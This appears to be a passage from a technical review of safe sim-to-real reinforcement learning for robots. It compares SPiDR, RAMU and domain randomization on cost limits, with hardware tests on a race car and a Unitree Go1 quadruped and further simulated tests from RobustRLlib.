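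Strong random pushes can disrupt training too. In Long and colleagues' experiments, PPO's training collapsed when they applied random forces of up to 100 newtons from the start, but recovered when they raised the limit gradually. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained simulated humanoids with strong random pushes every one to three seconds and found that fast versions of SAC and TD3 learned to walk where PPO struggled. Random pushes may therefore perform poorly partly because of PPO, the base algorithm that both Long and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used. Neither group compared its adversary with random pushes under SAC or TD3.

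## Safety limits on real robots: SPiDR, RAMU and domain randomization

A robot can follow every command and still damage itself by bending its joints too far. An engineer could subtract something from the reward for each overbent joint, but would then have to decide how much walking speed a joint is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Each step has a cost *c* as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost within a budget *d*:

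$$\max_{\pi}\;R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

A primal-dual method enforces the limit by putting a weight on the cost, raising the weight while the policy is over budget and lowering it otherwise. CRPO, a simpler method, reduces the cost when the estimated cost is over budget and increases the reward otherwise. Both methods limit the average cost, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still exceed the budget in some runs.

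The hardware tests described so far measured reward, falls or completed tasks. A policy can transfer well by those measures and still break a safety limit that it met in the simulator.

### How an average hides a violation

Domain randomization extends easily to this problem. The policy maximizes its average reward over the simulators while keeping its average cost within the budget. But if the budget is 10, a policy meets the limit even when its cost is 5 in half of the simulators and 15 in the other half, and the real robot may resemble the simulators where the cost is 15.

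*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average fails for another reason. A robot chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. One state earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, and the other does neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state 60 percent of the time and the careful action 50 percent. The budget allows exactly 60 percent, so training picks the bold action. In reality both probabilities are 10 points higher, so only the careful action stays within the budget. The simulators all make the same small error, so averaging over more of them doesn't help.

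### SPiDR's bound and its stand-in

SPiDR stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". It starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C(\pi,P^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C(\pi,P_\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big]$$

Here *P*\* is the real environment, and *P*_ξ is a simulator with randomly drawn settings ξ. The first term is the average cost in simulation, which ordinary randomization already limits. In the second term, *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation. *L* is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at every step can add a lot to the bound.

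If the whole right side stays within the budget, the real cost does too. The difficulty is that nobody can compute *W* without data from the real robot. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement among simulators. At each training step, the program gives the robot's current state and action to *n* simulators with different settings. It then adds up the variance of their predictions over all the components of the next state:

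$$\upsilon(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a)$$

The policy trains on the penalized cost *c̃* with an unchanged budget. Suppose half of the simulators predict that a joint will turn at 1.0 radian per second and the other half predict 1.4. The variance is 0.04, so with λ = 10 the penalty adds 0.4 to the action's cost. The policy can still take such actions, but they use up more of its budget.

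On a simulated cart-pole, the simulators' disagreement grew with motor force and was greatest when the pole was nearly upright, where a slightly different push changes which way it falls. The penalty therefore discourages strong actions in unstable states, whichever settings the simulators vary. This may be why it can help with errors that no simulator in the set reproduces.

In tests on three simulated robots, eight extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within the budget, and using up to 32 made training only slightly slower than ordinary randomization.

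### How close reality must be to the simulators

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with the exact mismatch penalty meets the limit on the real robot. For the variance, they prove a weaker statement. With high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}W(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\;\le\;\delta_n+C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon$$

The main assumption is that the real dynamics are close to the simulators. The KL divergence of the real dynamics from the average simulator must be at most ε for every state and action, and the same bound applies to each individual simulator. The sampling error δₙ shrinks as the number of simulators grows, but the term with ε does not.

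This assumption is strict. As with the KL balls of distributionally robust methods, the divergence is infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that has zero probability in the average simulator. For example, if a real car can skid but tires never slip in any of the simulators, the car could violate the assumption no matter how widely the engineer varies the engine's power.

The proof also assumes that the simulated next states have some minimum spread. Without it, there would be no penalty when all the simulators make the same wrong prediction. In the two-action example, the only spread comes from chance, and it is almost the same for both actions (a variance of 0.24 for the bold action and 0.25 for the careful one). The penalty then acts like a smaller budget and does not indicate which action is riskier.

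The costs used in the hardware tests violate another condition of the theory. The constant *L* exists only if the expected future cost changes gradually with the state, but the quadruped's cost jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a joint crosses a threshold, so there is no such constant at that threshold. The theory is a good reason to penalize disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that these robots stay within their limits.

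### RAMU: pessimism without randomized training

RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty) needs only one simulator. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for cases where engineers lack a fast simulator with adjustable settings. The robot acts in the nominal model throughout training, and RAMU changes only the value targets.

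From each recorded step, which took the robot from *s* to *s*′, the program makes five altered versions. It stretches or shrinks the change in every component of the state by a random amount of up to 20 percent, or 10 percent on average. It estimates the future cost after each version, sorts the five estimates from worst to best, and takes a weighted average:

$$\tilde s'_i=s+(s'-s)(1+x_i),\qquad y=c+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,Q_c(\tilde s'_i,a'_i)$$

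$$w_i=g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula is called the Wang transform and comes from insurance pricing. It gives the worst version a weight of about 0.46 and the others 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five estimated future costs are 10, 6, 5, 5 and 4, the target uses about 7.5 instead of their average, 6. RAMU weights rewards the same way, with the largest weight on the lowest value.

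Queeney and Benosman prove that this procedure is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an adversary reweights the altered models at every step. The adversary can't introduce a model that the program never samples. The alterations are also proportional to the simulated change, so if the simulator predicts that some component of the state won't change, every altered model predicts the same.

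Their tests used five simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a quadruped. Each policy had to keep its cost to at most 100 per 1,000-step episode. After training, they changed the pole's length, the walker's torso length or the quadruped's torso density. The table gives each method's reward and cost relative to the first row. All the methods used the same constrained algorithm, so differences from that row are base-relative gains.

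| Training | Policies within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Randomization of the tested quantity | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomization of another quantity | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

RAMU improved on standard training by 29 percentage points under a kind of shift that its training never directly simulated. It kept 23 points of that gain when all five versions of the next state had equal weight, so training on slightly altered next states accounts for more of the benefit than pessimism about them.

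In the two rows for randomization, the gain depended heavily on which quantity was varied in training. The better version drew values from the middle half of the test range, so some tests fell inside its training range and others outside it. The other version varied pole mass or floor friction, while the tests changed a different quantity, and it gained only 4 points. Adversarial training, in which an opponent replaced 5 percent of the actions with harmful ones, did about as well as RAMU.

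*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) is stricter than RAMU because it guards against the worst transition model, while RAMU guards against an unfavorable mixture of models. Its method stayed within the safety limit in 87 percent of test environments, compared with 80 percent for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

### A race car and a quadruped

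As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots. The first was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Hitting an obstacle incurred a safety cost that rose with speed. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint passed 75 percent of its limit in either direction. The legs can collide at such positions, which may make the robot fall or break the hardware.

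The SPiDR experiments used five policies for each setting, all trained in simulation. Each policy ran five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. The main comparison was with domain randomization under the same budget. Domain randomization is SPiDR with λ = 0, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

Policies trained with domain randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots, while policies trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with PPO instead of SAC and got the same result.

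SPiDR's caution did little to reduce its reward. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization both earned somewhat less than in simulation, by similar amounts. On the car, SPiDR earned more than domain randomization. The randomized policies drove fast and often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies stopped in time.

On the Go1, RAMU with its default settings followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 percent of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR completed every trial. With five policies and ten trials each, 12 percent would be six successes in fifty.

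RAMU's falls are weak evidence against its risk measure, because RAMU trained only in the nominal simulator and SPiDR trained in many. As and colleagues consider this difference the likely cause of the falls and note that engineers could combine RAMU with randomization. The ordinary randomized policies walked about as well as SPiDR's, so the penalty evidently wasn't what kept SPiDR upright. As and colleagues also didn't test a standard policy from the nominal simulator on the robot. Such a policy might have fallen every time, in which case RAMU's gain over it would be positive.

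### Choosing the penalty on the robot

As and colleagues call SPiDR's transfer "zero-shot", meaning the policy meets the limit without any training on the real robot. This is true of the policies, but they used the robots to choose λ. In their procedure, the engineer first estimates the typical size of υ in simulation and picks a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost. The engineer then tries the largest value on the real robot and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. On the car they tested λ = 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the policy with λ = 45 already met the limit while reaching the goal.

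If the first value is large enough, the robot stays within its limit from the first run, and later runs only recover lost reward. But the engineer has to judge in advance how large that is. SPiDR's setting was also chosen on the test robot, while RAMU kept values that its inventors had used for simulated walkers and cart-poles.

Domain randomization could have matched SPiDR if it had been tuned too, so As and colleagues tried two ways of tuning it. One was to train with a smaller budget. On the physical car, this lowered the cost, but the cost still exceeded the limit even with a training budget of zero. With that budget, the algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the limit in the simulator. A smaller budget makes the policy more cautious everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty makes it most cautious where the simulators disagree.

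For the other control, the researchers widened the randomization in simulation, expanding the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still broke the limit in the test. These controls make it less likely that SPiDR won only because of its extra setting, but the researchers tried only two smaller budgets and widened the range of only one of the car's properties.

The number of trials is small, but the difference was large, appeared on two very different robots and held for two base algorithms on the Go1. The test also used five training seeds per setting, which is more than most hardware studies use. However, SPiDR's inventors ran the test and chose the cost functions, and no other group has yet reported a hardware test of the method.

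### Changed parameters and missing physics

In simulation, As and colleagues compared the same methods on six tasks. Four were versions of tasks that Queeney and Benosman had used, or similar tasks, one was a navigation task with obstacles, and one was the race car. SPiDR met the safety limit on all six, while neither standard constrained training nor domain randomization met it on any.

Most of these tests involved a different kind of shift from the one used in training. For example, training varied the cart-pole's motor strength, and the test also changed the pole's length. The walker trained with varied motors and was tested with a longer or shorter torso. RAMU, which trained without randomization, performed about as well as SPiDR on the cart-pole, walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks.

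Only SPiDR met the safety limit in the race car test. The training simulator was a simple model that left out the forces between the tires and the ground. The test simulator included those forces and modeled the motor in more detail.

RAMU's alterations may imitate a longer pole better than a skid. A longer pole makes the system respond faster or slower, which RAMU can imitate by stretching or shrinking each change in the state. But if the training model predicts no sideways slip, stretching that prediction still gives no slip. SPiDR's simulators also lacked tire forces, so they couldn't simulate a skid either. Their predictions probably differed most for fast driving and sharp turns, and avoiding those also makes skids less likely.

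On this explanation, SPiDR works when the simulators disagree in the same states where they are all wrong. As and colleagues checked a version of this by comparing the penalty with the actual increase in cost from training to test. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, though only barely on the humanoid. If the simulators agreed about a dangerous maneuver, the robot would get no such protection.

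Randomization failed in these tests because the quantities it varied were mostly not the ones that changed. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, it did nearly as well as RAMU when it varied the right quantity. The results therefore support a penalty for uncertainty when engineers don't know what will change, but provide weaker support for one when they know.

### Opening a drawer under a joint limit

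*RobustRLlib* includes both methods, but not in its main grid. In two further simulated tests, Chen and colleagues compared PPO, domain randomization (DR-PPO), ATLA-PPO, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO. They trained three policies per method and ran 128 episodes per condition. All five methods had the same number of main training interactions on each task, but SPiDR also used extra predictions from eight auxiliary simulators.

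In one test, a Franka robot arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimeters. Each of the fourteen test conditions set one quantity outside the range randomized in training. For example, the drawer's damping varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value in training but was 0.25 or 2 times that value in the test. Delays were at most two control steps in training and three or four steps (50 or 67 milliseconds) in the test. An episode was within the safety limit if its total joint-limit cost stayed under 20.

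| Method | Drawer opened | Episodes within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

The two policies would have scored the same on a test that counted only open drawers. But DR-PPO never trained on the cost, so nothing in its objective discouraged extreme joint positions, which may be the easiest way to pull a drawer. The table shows that a robot doesn't learn to respect a limit from randomization alone. It doesn't show what SPiDR's uncertainty penalty adds, because that requires a comparison with a version of DR-PPO that has the same cost budget. As and colleagues did include that version in their own experiments.

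SPiDR-PPO stayed within the limit in 84 percent of episodes and exceeded it in about one in six. Its training constrains the average cost, so exceeding the limit in some episodes doesn't necessarily violate that constraint. An engineer who needs nearly every run to stay within the limit would have to train for that instead.

### A humanoid with delayed actions

In the other test, a simulated Unitree G1 had to walk for 20 seconds with its actions delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues plotted the share of episodes in which it stayed upright against its return across five conditions outside the randomization ranges, such as a very slippery floor.

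Chen and colleagues report in their main discussion that the two policies with the highest scores survived only about a quarter of the delayed episodes, but in their appendix they report that SPiDR-PPO led in both return and survival under delay. Both can be true if the two high scorers did best over the five conditions together and SPiDR-PPO did best when only the delay changed. Their remark that SPiDR-PPO kept both measures high on both tasks supports this reading. If SPiDR-PPO was instead one of the two high scorers, its leading survival rate was only about a quarter. The rates appear only as plotted points, so the size of its lead is hard to state.

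The methods also differed in how much delay their training included. PPO and RAMU-PPO trained without any, so every delay in testing was a kind of shift absent from their training. SPiDR-PPO trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, so only the 80-millisecond test fell outside its range. Whether DR-PPO trained with delay is less clear. Chen and colleagues say it trained on the same ranges as SPiDR-PPO, but the settings they list for it on the humanoid include only sensor noise and occasional pushes. If that list is complete, DR-PPO trained without delay, which could by itself explain a difference between it and SPiDR-PPO.

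SPiDR-PPO's constraint covered joint positions, as on the drawer task, rather than survival, so staying upright under delay is at most a useful side effect.

RAMU-PPO again used the default settings and the nominal simulator. It also adapted RAMU to PPO, although Queeney and Benosman designed RAMU for algorithms that learn action values from stored experience, which PPO does not do. The test therefore repeats the main weakness of the Go1 comparison. It is also not fully independent of SPiDR's inventors, since Laixi Shi is an author of both studies.
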